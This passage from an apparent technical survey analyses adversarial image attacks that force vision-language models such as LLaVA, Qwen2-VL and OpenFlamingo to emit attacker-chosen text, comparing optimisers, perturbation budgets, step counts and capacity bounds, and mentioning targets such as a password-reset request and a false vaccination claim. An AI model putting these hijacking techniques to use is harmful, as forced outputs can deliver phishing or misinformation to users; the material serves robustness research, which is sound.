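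Attacks of this kind still use Adam. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), which works with budgets of at most 4/255, starts from the unaltered image and runs Adam for 500 steps. It then rounds the result to 8 bits and saves it at a size that the model's image processor won't change, because resizing would blend the optimised pixel values.

### Why plain gradient descent failed on LLaVA

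Wang and colleagues adopted Adam and the sigmoid because PGD had failed to produce exact outputs from LLaVA. They give two main reasons for the failure, and neither is very convincing.

One reason given is that the model computes the target's probability token by token, which makes the objective more complex than that of an attack on an image classifier. But the model only works token by token when it generates text. When the target is supplied, it computes every factor of that probability in one pass. A related difficulty is real, because the same pixels have to satisfy $L$ conditions at once, and a change that helps one token can hurt another. Wang and colleagues report that longer targets are harder, but the same conflict between tokens arises when the optimiser is Adam.

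The other reason is that projection makes the gradient discontinuous. PGD computes the gradient first and projects afterwards, so the gradient at a given image is the same with or without a projection. What projection can do is cancel part of a step once a pixel value has reached its limit. An ablation, meaning a test that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, gives some idea of how much the transformation helps. Wang and colleagues ran one on Phi3, another of their four open models:

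| Sigmoid transformation | Momentum | Success rate | Mean number of iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 71% | 104 |
| yes | no | 79% | 71 |
| no | yes | 88% | 45 |
| yes | yes | 96% | 26 |

Momentum and the transformation both help, momentum more so, and together they cut the number of iterations to a quarter. But the version with neither still succeeded 71 per cent of the time by the paper's own judge, which is evidence against the idea that plain gradient descent can't handle this objective. Small differences in the table also deserve little weight, because Phi3 scored 96 per cent here but 90 per cent at the default momentum setting in a neighbouring test.

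Another possible culprit is the choice to maximise a probability instead of its logarithm. In exact arithmetic this makes no difference to signed PGD. If $P$ is the probability of the whole target, then

$$\nabla P=P\,\nabla\log P$$

and since $P$ is positive, the two gradients point in the same direction and have the same signs. PGD would take identical steps with either one.

But computers don't use exact arithmetic. If ten target tokens each start with a probability of one in 100,000, their product is $10^{-50}$. The smallest positive number in single precision is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The gradient is then also zero, and PGD never changes the image. Adding up logarithms avoids this problem, since the same ten tokens give a loss of about 115.

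Unless the PGD trial ran on different code, underflow doesn't explain why PGD failed and Adam succeeded. Underflow could have stopped PGD, but it would have stopped Adam sooner, because Adam squares the gradient, which makes small numbers far smaller. Adam's step also shrinks almost to nothing when the gradient is much smaller than its constant $c$, usually around $10^{-8}$. Since VMA works, its program very probably uses logarithms, whatever the formulas in the paper suggest.

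There is better evidence for the two remaining explanations, the step size and the number of steps. In another test on Phi3, changing only Adam's learning rate moved VMA's success from 10 per cent at 0.001 to 46 per cent at 0.01 and 90 per cent at 0.1. A poor step size could easily have ruined PGD in the same way. The number of steps matters as well, as it did for Schlarmann and Hein. Bailey and colleagues, who trained for up to 12 hours on a single GPU, got exact outputs from a LLaVA model with gradient descent. Their task was harder, because each image had to work for prompts not used in training. They used a different version of LLaVA, so their result isn't a direct refutation. A fair test would tune the step size separately for PGD and Adam and give both the same number of iterations on the same model.

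### Optimising in normalised pixel space

Before an image reaches the encoder, software normalises it by subtracting a fixed mean from each colour channel and dividing by a fixed standard deviation. Li and colleagues optimise the perturbation on the normalised values instead of on the original 0–1 scale. They clip the values at every step so that the result stays valid when they convert it back to pixels.

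The test required one perturbation to produce a different target sentence for each kind of picture. The perturbation was either a visible frame around the image or a set of small patches in its corners. An output counted as a success only if its tokens matched the target in content and order. The table gives success on test images, first with optimisation in ordinary pixel space and then with the full method.

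| | Frame, 2 targets | Frame, 5 targets | Corners, 2 targets | Corners, 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0% → 95% | 43% → 63% | 13% → 88% | 3% → 49% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0% → 93% | 0% → 66% | 38% → 98% | 19% → 45% |
| InternVL3 | 78% → 98% | 73% → 80% | 55% → 100% | 40% → 82% |

Removing the normalised space cut success by 49.5 percentage points on average, from about 80 per cent to 30. The other new component, a term that widens the gap between the right target and the competing ones, added only about three points over the same twelve tests. In the worst cases, the attack failed on the training images too. On Qwen2.5-VL, the pixel-space frame reached only 0 and 2 per cent success on those images, so the optimiser had never found a working perturbation.

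Li and colleagues' own results contradict their conclusion that the attack requires the change of space. The attack worked fairly well on InternVL3 without it. They also ran Bailey and colleagues' method, which works in ordinary pixel space, as a baseline. With five targets in the corners, it scored 84 per cent on InternVL3, slightly above the full method's 82. On LLaVA-1.5 it scored 47 per cent, against the full method's 49.

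The pattern of failures is also odd. On LLaVA-1.5, the pixel-space frame scored 0 per cent with two targets and 43 per cent with five, which should be harder. If pixel space were fundamentally unsuitable, the easier task should not have been the one that failed. Such erratic results are more typical of an optimiser with a badly chosen step size.

If $s$ is the standard deviation of a colour channel, a pixel value equals $s$ times its normalised value plus a constant. The gradient in normalised space is therefore $s$ times the pixel gradient, and converting the step back to pixels multiplies it by $s$ again. With plain gradient descent, the update Li and colleagues print, a step in normalised space thus moves a pixel $s^2$ times as far as a step in pixel space at the same learning rate. For $s=0.25$, that is a sixteenth as far.

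The standard deviations for the three channels are also nearly equal, at 0.26 to 0.28 in CLIP's normalisation, so apart from the clipping, optimising in normalised space is almost the same as using a smaller learning rate in pixel space. Li and colleagues don't report the learning rates for the two versions. If both used the same one, most of the 49.5 points may come from the smaller step, and an attacker could get much of the benefit by tuning the learning rate on ordinary pixels.

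## Theory: how many tokens an image could control

Better optimisation only helps if some image within the budget can force the target. Such images clearly exist for targets of about a sentence. For longer targets, the number of possible images limits how many tokens an image could control, though the limit for real models is probably much lower.

### The counting bound

With a fixed prompt and greedy decoding, a model gives one answer to each image. If an attacker can choose among $2^B$ images, the model can give at most $2^B$ different answers. A vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows $V^L$ sequences of length $L$, so the attacker can force any sequence of that length only if

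$$V^L\le 2^B,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad L\le\frac{B}{\log_2 V}$$

Here $B$ is the number of adjustable bits. At a budget of 1/255, each pixel value in an 8-bit file has three options, which gives $\log_2 3\approx 1.58$ bits. The 338,688 values in a LLaVA-1.5 image hold about 537,000 bits. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the image could control at most about 34,000 tokens.

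The bound limits how long a sequence can be if an image must be able to force every possible sequence of that length. Some much longer sequences may still be easy to force. For instance, Wang and colleagues made images that kept VLMs writing for 10,000 tokens. In some of the printed examples, most of the output is one short fragment repeated over and over, which takes few bits to specify.

The bound also does not guarantee that an image can force a shorter target. An attacker could reach the bound only if every image produced a different answer, and in practice vast numbers of slightly different images produce the same one. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) applies the same count to vectors that replace text in a model's input, with the caveat that the usable information depends on the encoder and on the model that receives the vectors.

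Counting also leaves out much of the effect of a larger budget. Raising the budget from 1/255 to 16/255 increases the options per value from 3 to 33, which only triples the number of bits. But it also lets the attacker move each value sixteen times as far, which may matter more.

### Fort's scaling law

Fort's experiments on text-only language models also measured how many input bits an attacker needs in order to fix one bit of output. The attacker adds numbers to the vectors of the first few input tokens, just after the model has looked those vectors up, and tries to dictate the text that follows. Fort's law for the longest target that this attack can force is

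$$t_{\max}=\kappa\,\frac{f\,a}{n},\qquad \kappa=\frac{d\,p}{\chi\,\log_2 V}$$

The attacker controls the vectors of $a$ tokens. Each vector has $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, and the attacker may change a fraction $f$ of the numbers in each. The same perturbation has to work for $n$ different pairs of context and target. The vocabulary size is $V$, as before. The attack multiplier κ is the number of target tokens that one fully controlled vector can determine. The attack resistance χ is the number of input bits needed to determine each output bit.

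The formula for κ defines χ as the ratio of the $dp$ bits in one vector to the $\kappa\log_2 V$ bits in the κ tokens it fixes. If χ were 1, the law would match the counting bound. The empirical parts of the law are that target length grows in proportion to $fa/n$ and that χ is similar across models.

For each trial, Fort drew a random context and a random target from the vocabulary, then ran Adam on the teacher-forced loss for 300 steps. Random targets are a hard test because the model can't guess later tokens from earlier ones. An attack succeeded if greedy decoding produced the target. Fort fitted a curve to the success rate at different target lengths and took $t_{\max}$ as the length at which the curve fell to 50 per cent.

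On Pythia-1.4B, Fort varied $a$ from 1 to 8, $n$ from 1 to 8 and $f$ from 1/8 to 1. The results lay close to a single straight line in $fa/n$, so an attacker who controls half of one vector can force about as long a target as one who controls the whole vector but has to serve two contexts at once. The longest targets under control had about 1,000 tokens, which is what eight vectors at 128 tokens each would give. The full results, with $p=16$ throughout, were:

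| Model | Parameters | Numbers per vector ($d$) | Tokens controlled per vector (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
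| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |

Fort's abstract gives a resistance of about 16 to 25 bits, but only the Pythia models fit that range. The other three models need 27 to 49 bits. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have vectors of the same length and vocabularies of almost the same size, yet one vector controls three times as many tokens in Pythia-1.4B as in Phi-1. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B, but each one controls fewer tokens. The size of the vectors clearly matters, but the law could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three for a new model.

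It is also unclear what the 50 per cent refers to. As the method is described, an attack succeeds only if the model continues with the target, but the captions of the success curves describe the fraction of target tokens that were correct. If the curves show that fraction, κ is greater than the length at which half of the attacks gave an exact match.

Fort suspects that models don't use all 16 bits of each number. If so, the attacker has fewer than $dp$ usable bits, and the calculated χ overstates the model's resistance. Arbitrary vectors are also unlike anything the model saw in training, which Fort uses to explain why χ was only 8.3 when the attack on Pythia-70M replaced text tokens instead.

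In a VLM, the user's question often comes between the image and the answer. Fort tested a similar gap on Pythia-70M by placing random tokens between the altered vector and the target. Gaps of up to about 100 tokens made no visible difference. With a gap of 2,000 tokens, one vector still controlled about 8 target tokens, a third of the usual number.

### How much text one vector can hold

Fort's models are small and date from 2023. Later work found that one vector in a newer model can control far more text. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a separate input vector for each text, so that a frozen language model would write the text when given only that vector. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could reproduce 1,568 tokens of book text or 792 tokens of random dictionary words. With Pythia-1.4B, the figures were 160 and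 139. The 139 is close to Fort's 128, but this is partly luck, because the success criteria differed and fragments of dictionary words are easier to predict than random tokens.

The number of tokens one vector could control depended on how unpredictable the text was. Kuratov and colleagues measured this unpredictability as cross-entropy, the teacher-forced loss in bits. For Llama-3.1-8B, one vector lowered it by about 4,900 bits on book text, 4,800 on recent fan fiction and 4,500 on random words. The model reproduced a text perfectly if the text's cross-entropy without the vector was below the model's limit. An attacker should therefore need far fewer bits to force "The train to Oslo leaves at noon" than to force seven random words. The counting bound, which assigns $\log_2 V$ bits to every token, is too pessimistic for ordinary sentences.

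Each vector in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits. With the model's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the counting bound is 1,931 tokens per vector. In the experiments, a vector increased the number of correct tokens on book text by about 426, or 22 per cent of the bound. It lowered the cross-entropy by about 2,120 bits. That is roughly 15 input bits per output bit, at the bottom of Fort's range. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, as Fort's law predicts. With 16 vectors, the model reproduced 7,168 tokens.

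These figures count a text as reproduced if more than 99 per cent of its tokens rank first under teacher forcing, so a text can count without matching exactly. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) also tested generation with greedy decoding. For Llama-3.1-8B at 1,568 tokens, teacher-forced accuracy was 99.96 per cent, but greedy decoding got only 40 per cent of the tokens right on average. The standard deviation was 49 points, about what we would expect if some texts came out whole and the rest failed almost immediately. In other runs, where teacher-forced accuracy stopped at about 99 per cent, greedy accuracy was below 1 per cent, because the remaining errors nearly always included one of the first two tokens.

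Tarasov and colleagues therefore lengthened the target one token at a time and required a perfect match at every stage. Llama-3.1-8B still reached 1,438 tokens on average. When they restricted the search to a smaller set of directions, which made the optimisation more stable, the model reached 1,697. So exact control over more than a thousand tokens is possible if the attacker can set an input vector freely.

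The gains from better optimisation were even larger on other models. Pythia-1.4B reached 430 tokens with a perfect match, whereas the earlier study reached 160 under a looser criterion. Restricting the search raised SmolLM2-1.7B from 335 tokens to 957. These results, including Fort's, are therefore lower limits on what the models can do. χ might well have been smaller if Fort had run the optimiser for more than 300 steps.

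More than one laboratory has reproduced text exactly from optimised vectors. In *Memory Tokens* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B reproduced each test text from a single optimised vector, and smaller models reproduced fewer. *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation* (2025) reports that a frozen model can produce an accurate sequence of several tokens in a single pass, without using its own earlier output. It also cites Kuratov and colleagues' observation that vectors trained for the same text from different starting points often end up far apart. Many different inputs can therefore produce the same output, which helps explain why χ is well above 1 and presumably makes a working input easier to find.

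Longer targets leave less room for error, however. Tarasov and colleagues plotted accuracy around their solutions for one text and found that the region of near-perfect reconstruction shrank as the target grew from 100 to 1,000 tokens. If images behave similarly, rounding the pixel values would be more likely to spoil a long target than a short one.

### An estimate for an image

None of these studies makes the calculation for an image, but Fort's figures allow a rough estimate. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At a budget of 1/255, each value has three options, so together they hold about 239,000 bits. At 20 input bits per output bit, this would fix about 11,900 bits of output, or about 764 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. The estimate is about 1,020 tokens with Fort's lowest resistance and about 310 with the highest.

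This estimate assumes that a bit of pixel value gives as much control as a bit of a language model's input vector, which nobody has tested. Fort's Pythia results can also be read as roughly 20 input numbers per output token, regardless of their precision. If that ratio carried over to pixels, the same image could control about 7,500 tokens, ten times as many. But a pixel value with three options is very different from a 16-bit number, and it isn't obvious whether comparing bits or counting numbers is fairer.

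An image may well control fewer tokens than either figure, because an image attacker can't set the vectors freely and directly, as Fort's attacker could, and the vision encoder may turn many different perturbations into nearly the same vectors. On the other hand, a sentence in ordinary English needs fewer bits than the random tokens behind Fort's figures, and a longer optimisation might have found lower values of χ. Even 310 tokens is several paragraphs, so the estimate makes it unlikely that attacks with targets of one or two sentences fail for lack of bits.

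### VMA's argument from certified radii

Wang and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that VLMs are more sensitive to changes in the image than to changes in the text. It compares two certified radii, which are distances within which no change to the input can alter the output. The argument covers only the first output token.

For images, the change is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Suppose the model's usual first token still comes out with probability $p_A$ under this noise, and the most likely alternative has probability $p_B$. A theorem from work on image classifiers then gives a radius for the smoothed model, which outputs whichever token is most common under noise:

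$$R_{\text{image}}=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right]$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. If $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is 1.28σ.

For text, the change is a replacement of words by synonyms. Wang and colleagues treat each replacement as a shift in the word's vector and describe the shifts by a staircase-shaped distribution with a parameter ω between 0 and 1. This gives

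$$R_{\text{text}}=\max\left\{\frac{1}{2\omega}\ln\frac{p_A}{p_B},\;-\frac{1}{\omega}\ln(1-p_A+p_B)\right\}$$

With the same probabilities as before, the radius is $1.61/\omega$.

The proof assumes that $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the same for both kinds of change, with $p_A$ between 0.6 and 0.9 and $p_B$ between 0.1 and 0.4. It then shows that the ratio of the image radius to the text radius goes to zero as $p_A$ approaches 1 and $p_B$ approaches 0. Because the image noise applies to pixels and the text shifts apply to vectors, Wang and colleagues also assume that the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, is at least 1. They conclude that the image radius is smaller than the text radius.

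One gap in the proof is that its limit lies outside the range of probabilities it assumes. This is easy to repair, because putting values from that range into the two formulas gives a smaller image radius whenever σω is below about 0.88. But σ depends on the scale of the pixel values. Noise with a σ of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 meets the condition for any permitted ω, but on a scale from 0 to 255 the same noise has a σ of 25.5, and the inequality reverses unless ω is very small. Because the result changes with the choice of units, it can't show which input is more vulnerable.

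The proof still lacks a link between the units, because the Lipschitz premise only limits how much the encoder can enlarge a change, and the proof requires the encoder to actually enlarge it. For example, an encoder that can double some changes may still shrink most of them.

Even a sound proof would not show that an attacker can force a chosen sequence. A small certified radius means that the guarantee covers only small changes, but the changes just beyond that radius may all be harmless.

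Changing a token is much easier than forcing a particular one. Noise might turn "A wooden bench" into "The wooden bench", which brings the attacker no closer to a target sentence about Oslo. An extreme example is a model that switches between two fixed answers at the slightest noise. Its certified radius would be tiny, but no image could make it write anything except those two answers. A result about random noise and a single token therefore can't show that an image could force a chosen sequence. The exact outputs that Wang and colleagues print are much better evidence of control.

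### Semantic Router's expansion theorem

Li and colleagues ask when one perturbation can make different kinds of picture produce different target texts, and they prove a limit on what such a perturbation can do. The theorem assumes that for each target text $i$, some image embedding $\hat z_i$ makes the language model write that text. The perturbation δ must then satisfy $\phi(x_i+\delta)=\hat z_i$ for every picture $x_i$, where φ is the vision encoder.

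Adding the same perturbation to two pictures leaves the difference between them unchanged. If the encoder can stretch distances by a factor of at most $L$, then

$$\|\hat z_i-\hat z_j\|=\|\phi(x_i+\delta)-\phi(x_j+\delta)\|\le L\,\|x_i-x_j\|$$

Li and colleagues define the required expansion ratio as the distance between the two target embeddings divided by the distance between the two pictures. If it exceeds $L$ for any pair, no perturbation can work. For example, if two pictures are 10 units apart and their target embeddings are 50 apart, the encoder would have to stretch the difference fivefold, which is impossible when $L$ is 4. The theorem also suggests why similar pictures are harder to send to different targets. The required ratio grows as the distance between the pictures shrinks, and two frames from the same dashboard camera may be very close together.

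The conclusion depends heavily on the choice of target embeddings. If images behave like the vectors in Kuratov and colleagues' study, many embeddings that are far apart will produce the same text. The attacker needs only one suitable pair, so the relevant distance is the shortest one between the set of embeddings that produce one text and the set that produce the other. If those sets lie next to each other, the distance is close to zero and the theorem rules out almost nothing. The theorem also gives only a necessary condition, so a pair with a ratio below $L$ may still be impossible. It doesn't apply to an attack with one picture and one target, because there is no pair to compare.

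To explain how a successful perturbation works, Li and colleagues use a linear approximation:

$$\phi(x_i+\delta)\approx\phi(\delta)+J_\delta\,x_i$$

Here $J_\delta$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at δ. The formula treats the perturbation as the starting point and the picture as a small change to it, which reverses the usual view of an adversarial image. The term $\phi(\delta)$ moves the features of all the pictures to a new region, and the second term pushes those of each class towards that class's target. The features in LLaVA-1.5 followed this pattern. Those of the altered pictures formed a group well away from those of the unaltered ones, with a separate cluster for each class, and those of a black image with only the perturbation added lay in the middle of the group.

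Li and colleagues caution that their analysis is qualitative and gives no exact guarantees, because the approximation gets worse as the picture's contribution grows. They scaled a picture to different magnitudes and measured the error relative to the true features. At a magnitude of 1, the error was 3 per cent for InternVL3, 20 per cent for LLaVA-1.5 and 49 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL. At 50, it was 41, 91 and 85 per cent respectively. If these magnitudes are ordinary vector lengths, real pictures lie far outside the range where the approximation is accurate, since a plain mid-grey image at LLaVA-1.5's resolution has a length of about 290 on the 0–1 scale. The inequality behind the theorem follows directly from the definition of $L$ and doesn't need the approximation, so the caveat weakens the explanation of how the attack works more than it weakens the impossibility result.

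The theorem considers targets two at a time. For larger numbers, Li and colleagues suggest that a small perturbation runs out of information capacity, but a simple count of bits doesn't support this. Their corner patches contain 1,600 pixels that can take any value, or 38,400 bits. Eight one-word targets take only a few hundred bits to specify, or several thousand at Fort's rate of 20 to one, yet with eight such targets the patches failed completely on two of the three models. The count leaves out the need to distinguish eight kinds of picture, so the difficulty more likely lies there, or in the optimisation, than in storing the words.

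## Experiments with one image and one prompt

An attack is easiest when the attacker has the model's weights, knows the user's prompt and can compute a new perturbation for each image. If the attack fails even then, the likely causes are a small perturbation budget, too little optimisation, or a target that is too long or too unnatural for the model.

### Exact captions before modern VLMs

Researchers were forcing exact sentences from image-captioning models years before today's VLMs existed. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced an attack called Show-and-Fool. It targets Show-and-Tell, a captioning model that takes no prompt. In Show-and-Tell, an image network turns the picture into a vector, and a recurrent network writes the caption, carrying a running state from each word to the next.

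Show-and-Fool has no fixed budget. Instead, it minimises

$$c\cdot\text{loss}(x+\delta)+\|\delta\|_2^2$$

where the second term is the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. A larger $c$ favours success over invisibility. Chen and colleagues started with $c=1$, multiplied it by ten until the attack worked, and then looked for a smaller value that still worked.

Their main loss compares scores instead of adding up log-probabilities. If $u_{i,k}$ is the model's score for token $k$ at position $i$, given the correct target tokens before it, the loss is

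$$\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\max\Big(-\gamma,\;\max_{k\ne\hat y_i}u_{i,k}-u_{i,\hat y_i}\Big)$$

Each term falls as the target token's score rises relative to the highest score among the other tokens, and stops falling once the target leads by γ. Optimisation can then focus on the target tokens that don't yet rank first. This suits greedy decoding, where only the ranking matters, but the ordinary teacher-forced loss gave similar results.

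Show-and-Fool produced exactly the target caption for 95.8 per cent of 1,000 photographs. Each attack took 1,000 steps of Adam, or about 38 seconds on one consumer graphics card. For an image of the encoder's usual size, the average distortion works out to roughly half a level per pixel value on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, though individual values may have changed much more.

The loss, as printed, omits the symbol that ends the caption. The model still stopped in the right place, presumably because the targets were complete captions of a kind it already wrote. Chen and colleagues took them from Show-and-Tell's descriptions of other photographs. They wanted to exclude failures caused by the model being unable to write the target sentence; a model trained only on active sentences, they reasoned, could not write a passive one. The 95.8 per cent therefore applies only to sentences that the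 model might write for a different picture.

Attacking only the image network was much less effective. Two standard attacks made that network assign a chosen label to each of 800 images. But when Show-and-Tell captioned the same images, the label or a broader category for it appeared in only 34.5 per cent of captions for one attack and 22.4 per cent for the other, even though the perturbations were larger.

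*Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to three captioning models, with five target captions for each of 1,000 images. One of its two methods forced the exact caption in 99.3 per cent of cases on Show-Attend-and-Tell and 99.2 per cent on SCST, but only 44.0 per cent on Show-and-Tell.

They attribute the gap to when the image enters the model. Show-and-Tell receives the image vector only once, before the first word, while the other two models receive visual features at every word. Consistent with this explanation, success on Show-and-Tell was lower for words later in the caption. Modern VLMs are more like the other two because the language model can use the image vectors at every step.

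The same method that got 44 per cent reached 71.3 per cent on another trained copy of Show-and-Tell with different settings. On that copy, Xu and colleagues also reran Show-and-Fool and got 65.9 per cent, far below the original 95.8. They fixed the balance between success and distortion at 1, whereas Chen and colleagues raised theirs, $c$, as high as 10,000 for the hardest images. This difference probably accounts for much of the gap.

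### OpenFlamingo

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein attacked a version of OpenFlamingo that joins a CLIP encoder to a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model is old, but the experiment is still useful because it varies the number of attack steps, the maximum size of the perturbation and the target output.

In the first test, scored by containment at a budget of 1/255, success rose from 12 per cent after 100 steps to 56 per cent after 500, 69 per cent after 1,000 and 83 per cent after 5,000. There was no sign of a firm ceiling, but returns diminished. Going from 500 to 1,000 steps added 13 points, while going from 1,000 to 5,000 added only 14.

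A second test compared two targets, a four-word request to reset a password and an eight-word false claim about vaccination. Every attack ran for 500 steps. Some prompts included four context images, which are captioned examples that show the model what to do.

| Target and images | Success at 1/255 | Success at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Four words, no context images | 51.66% | 100% |
| Four words, context images present but unaltered | 53.20% | 100% |
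| Four words, all five images altered | 86.00% | 100% |
| Eight words, no context images | 4.00% | 83.80% |
| Eight words, context images present but unaltered | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| Eight words, all five images altered | 23.20% | 100% |

The paper describes samples of 1,000 images, but 51.66 per cent of 1,000 is not a whole number, so at least that score probably comes from a smaller sample. The score is close to the 56 per cent in the first test, which suggests that the unnamed target in that test was the four-word one.

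Adding unaltered context images made little difference to the attack. Altering all five images helped a great deal because the attacker had five times as many pixel values to work with, though none changed by more than before.

At 1/255, the attack forced the eight-word target 4 per cent of the time, which is lower than the target's length alone would suggest. The rate would have been about 27 per cent if each half had been as hard to force as the four-word target and the two halves had succeeded independently. The later words may have been harder to force, the sentence may have been a less natural caption, or it may have split into more than twice as many tokens as the four-word target.

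Probably either 500 steps were too few, or changes of one brightness level could not move the image vectors far enough in the right direction. A lack of bits is an unlikely explanation, since even the lowest estimate from Fort's results was about 310 tokens at this budget.

### VMA on four open models

By 2025, researchers were reporting high success rates on several VLMs. The table shows the results of Wang and colleagues' main test of VMA by model and prompt. Two of the five prompts were unsafe requests of the kind models are trained to refuse. Each entry covers 100 combinations of image and target, and the last column is the mean of the five before it.

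| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 97% | 100% | 83% | 95% | 97% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 91% | 90% | 91% | 85% | 90% | 89.4% |
| Phi3 | 96% | 93% | 78% | 92% | 88% | 89.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 96% | 93% | 78% | 92% | 90% | 89.8% |

These are judged rates, not exact matches, and the paper doesn't state the budget for this test.

The table's 20 entries average 90.75 per cent, but the text gives 90.25. The paper also reports 90.25 per cent for its hijacking test, where it matches the mean of the results at the two larger budgets, so the figure may have ended up in the wrong section. The half-point difference is too small to matter. Phi3 and DeepSeek-VL also have identical scores on four of the five prompts. This would be an unlikely coincidence with 100 attacks per score, so one of the two rows may contain a copying error.

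The third prompt was the hardest for every model except Qwen2-VL. The drop is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 100, so the prompt's wording evidently matters even when the attacker knows it in advance.

The printed targets are short. Most are ordinary captions of 6 to 13 words, one is a sentence announcing the attack, and another is the name of a conference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that longer targets are harder, but they don't break these results down by length. Longer targets could therefore have failed often without this being visible in the average.

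### Whether VMA came first

Wang and colleagues write in their VMA paper that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs is the first work to show that an imperceptible perturbation can precisely manipulate each token in a VLM's output. Earlier results contradict this. Bailey and colleagues had already reported 99 per cent exact match on a LLaVA model with a perturbation limit of 8/255, using images that also had to work for prompts not used in training. Wang and colleagues credit them with making a model output specific strings, but write in the next paragraph that no existing work can precisely manipulate a VLM's output.

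The two other precedents are less direct. Show-and-Fool forced exact captions in 2017, but it attacked a captioning model that took no prompt. Schlarmann and Hein attacked a VLM and reached 100 per cent success on a short target at 4/255, but they counted outputs that had other words around the target. VMA does add breadth, since one method worked on four models and a wide range of tasks.

The optimiser is not entirely new either. Show-and-Fool also used Adam, together with a change of variables based on the hyperbolic tangent, and VMA's sigmoid is the same curve after rescaling:

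$$\sigma(z)=\tfrac12\big(1+\tanh(z/2)\big)$$

The main difference is that Show-and-Fool's transformation keeps each pixel value within the full range of the image, while VMA's keeps it within the budget.

Wang and colleagues report that plain PGD failed on LLaVA, but they don't give the step size, number of steps or perturbation budget, so their result is only weak evidence of how hard the task is.

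### Budget and steps

The budget clearly matters when it is small. On OpenFlamingo, raising it from 1/255 to 4/255 with the same number of steps increased success on the eight-word target from 4 per cent to 83.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues found a similarly steep rise on Show-Attend-and-Tell when they varied the penalty on distortion. The first column gives the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

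| Mean distortion | Exact captions |
|---|---|
| 0.27 | 1.2% |
| 0.75 | 41.3% |
| 1.69 | 94.0% |
| 4.28 | 99.3% |
| 7.67 | 99.5% |
| 8.64 | 99.6% |

Most of the gain comes as the perturbation grows from 0.27 to 1.69. Increasing it fivefold from there adds less than six points.

The images on which Show-and-Fool failed follow the same pattern. Chen and colleagues compared the captions for these images with the targets at each value of $c$. BLEU-4 rose from 25.2 to 41.5 as $c$ went from 1 to 10. Raising $c$ further to 10,000 increased the distortion from 3.4 to 23.3 but BLEU-4 only to 41.7. Something other than perturbation size was blocking these attacks, perhaps an optimiser stuck in a poor region or a target that didn't suit the image.

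A larger budget doesn't help much if the attack optimises the wrong objective. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, the attacker has access only to the vision encoder and tries to make one picture's vectors resemble those of another, randomly chosen picture. At the larger budgets, the attack succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, but on Phi-3.5-Vision its success rate stayed at about 2 per cent at every budget. The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust, yet VMA, which optimises the output text through the whole model, had a judged success rate of 89.4 per cent on Phi3, a model from the same family. The models and success criteria differ, but the comparison suggests that much of Phi-3.5-Vision's apparent robustness is due to the attack targeting only the encoder.

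The number of steps is harder to compare across studies because a step of APGD isn't equivalent to a step of Adam, and the budgets and targets also differed. *FreezeVLA* (2025), an attack that makes robot-control models stop acting, was tested with 50 to 300 image steps and gained most from the first 200. VMA needed an average of 26 iterations on Phi3 with its best settings, while results on OpenFlamingo were still improving between 1,000 and 5,000 iterations.

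More steps can partly make up for a smaller perturbation budget, and vice versa. On OpenFlamingo, 500 steps at 4/255 forced the four-word target every time, while 5,000 steps at 1/255, probably with the same target, succeeded 83 per cent of the time. A failure at a small budget after a few hundred steps is therefore weak evidence that no working image exists. The loss curve is more informative. If the loss is still falling at the end, more steps will probably help, but if it has levelled off in several runs from different starting points, the budget or the target is more likely to be the cause.

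### Length and wording of the target

Longer targets give the optimiser more conditions to satisfy, but attacks can still succeed often when the target is more than a few words long. Li and colleagues tested single perturbations that each had to produce two different sentences for two kinds of picture. When each sentence had 15 words, the success rate was still 78 per cent on a Qwen model and 83 per cent on an InternVL model. An attacker with one picture and one target has an easier task, but these perturbations were visible frames or patches rather than faint changes to the whole image.

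Forcing fewer words is not always easier. Xu and colleagues also tried partial captions, in which they chose the words for some positions and left the model to fill in the rest. Their first method forced 99.3 per cent of complete captions on Show-Attend-and-Tell, but the rate fell to 91.5 per cent with one free position, 75.9 per cent with two and 56.0 per cent with three. The rate for their second method fell less, from 98.1 per cent to 75.3 per cent with three free positions.

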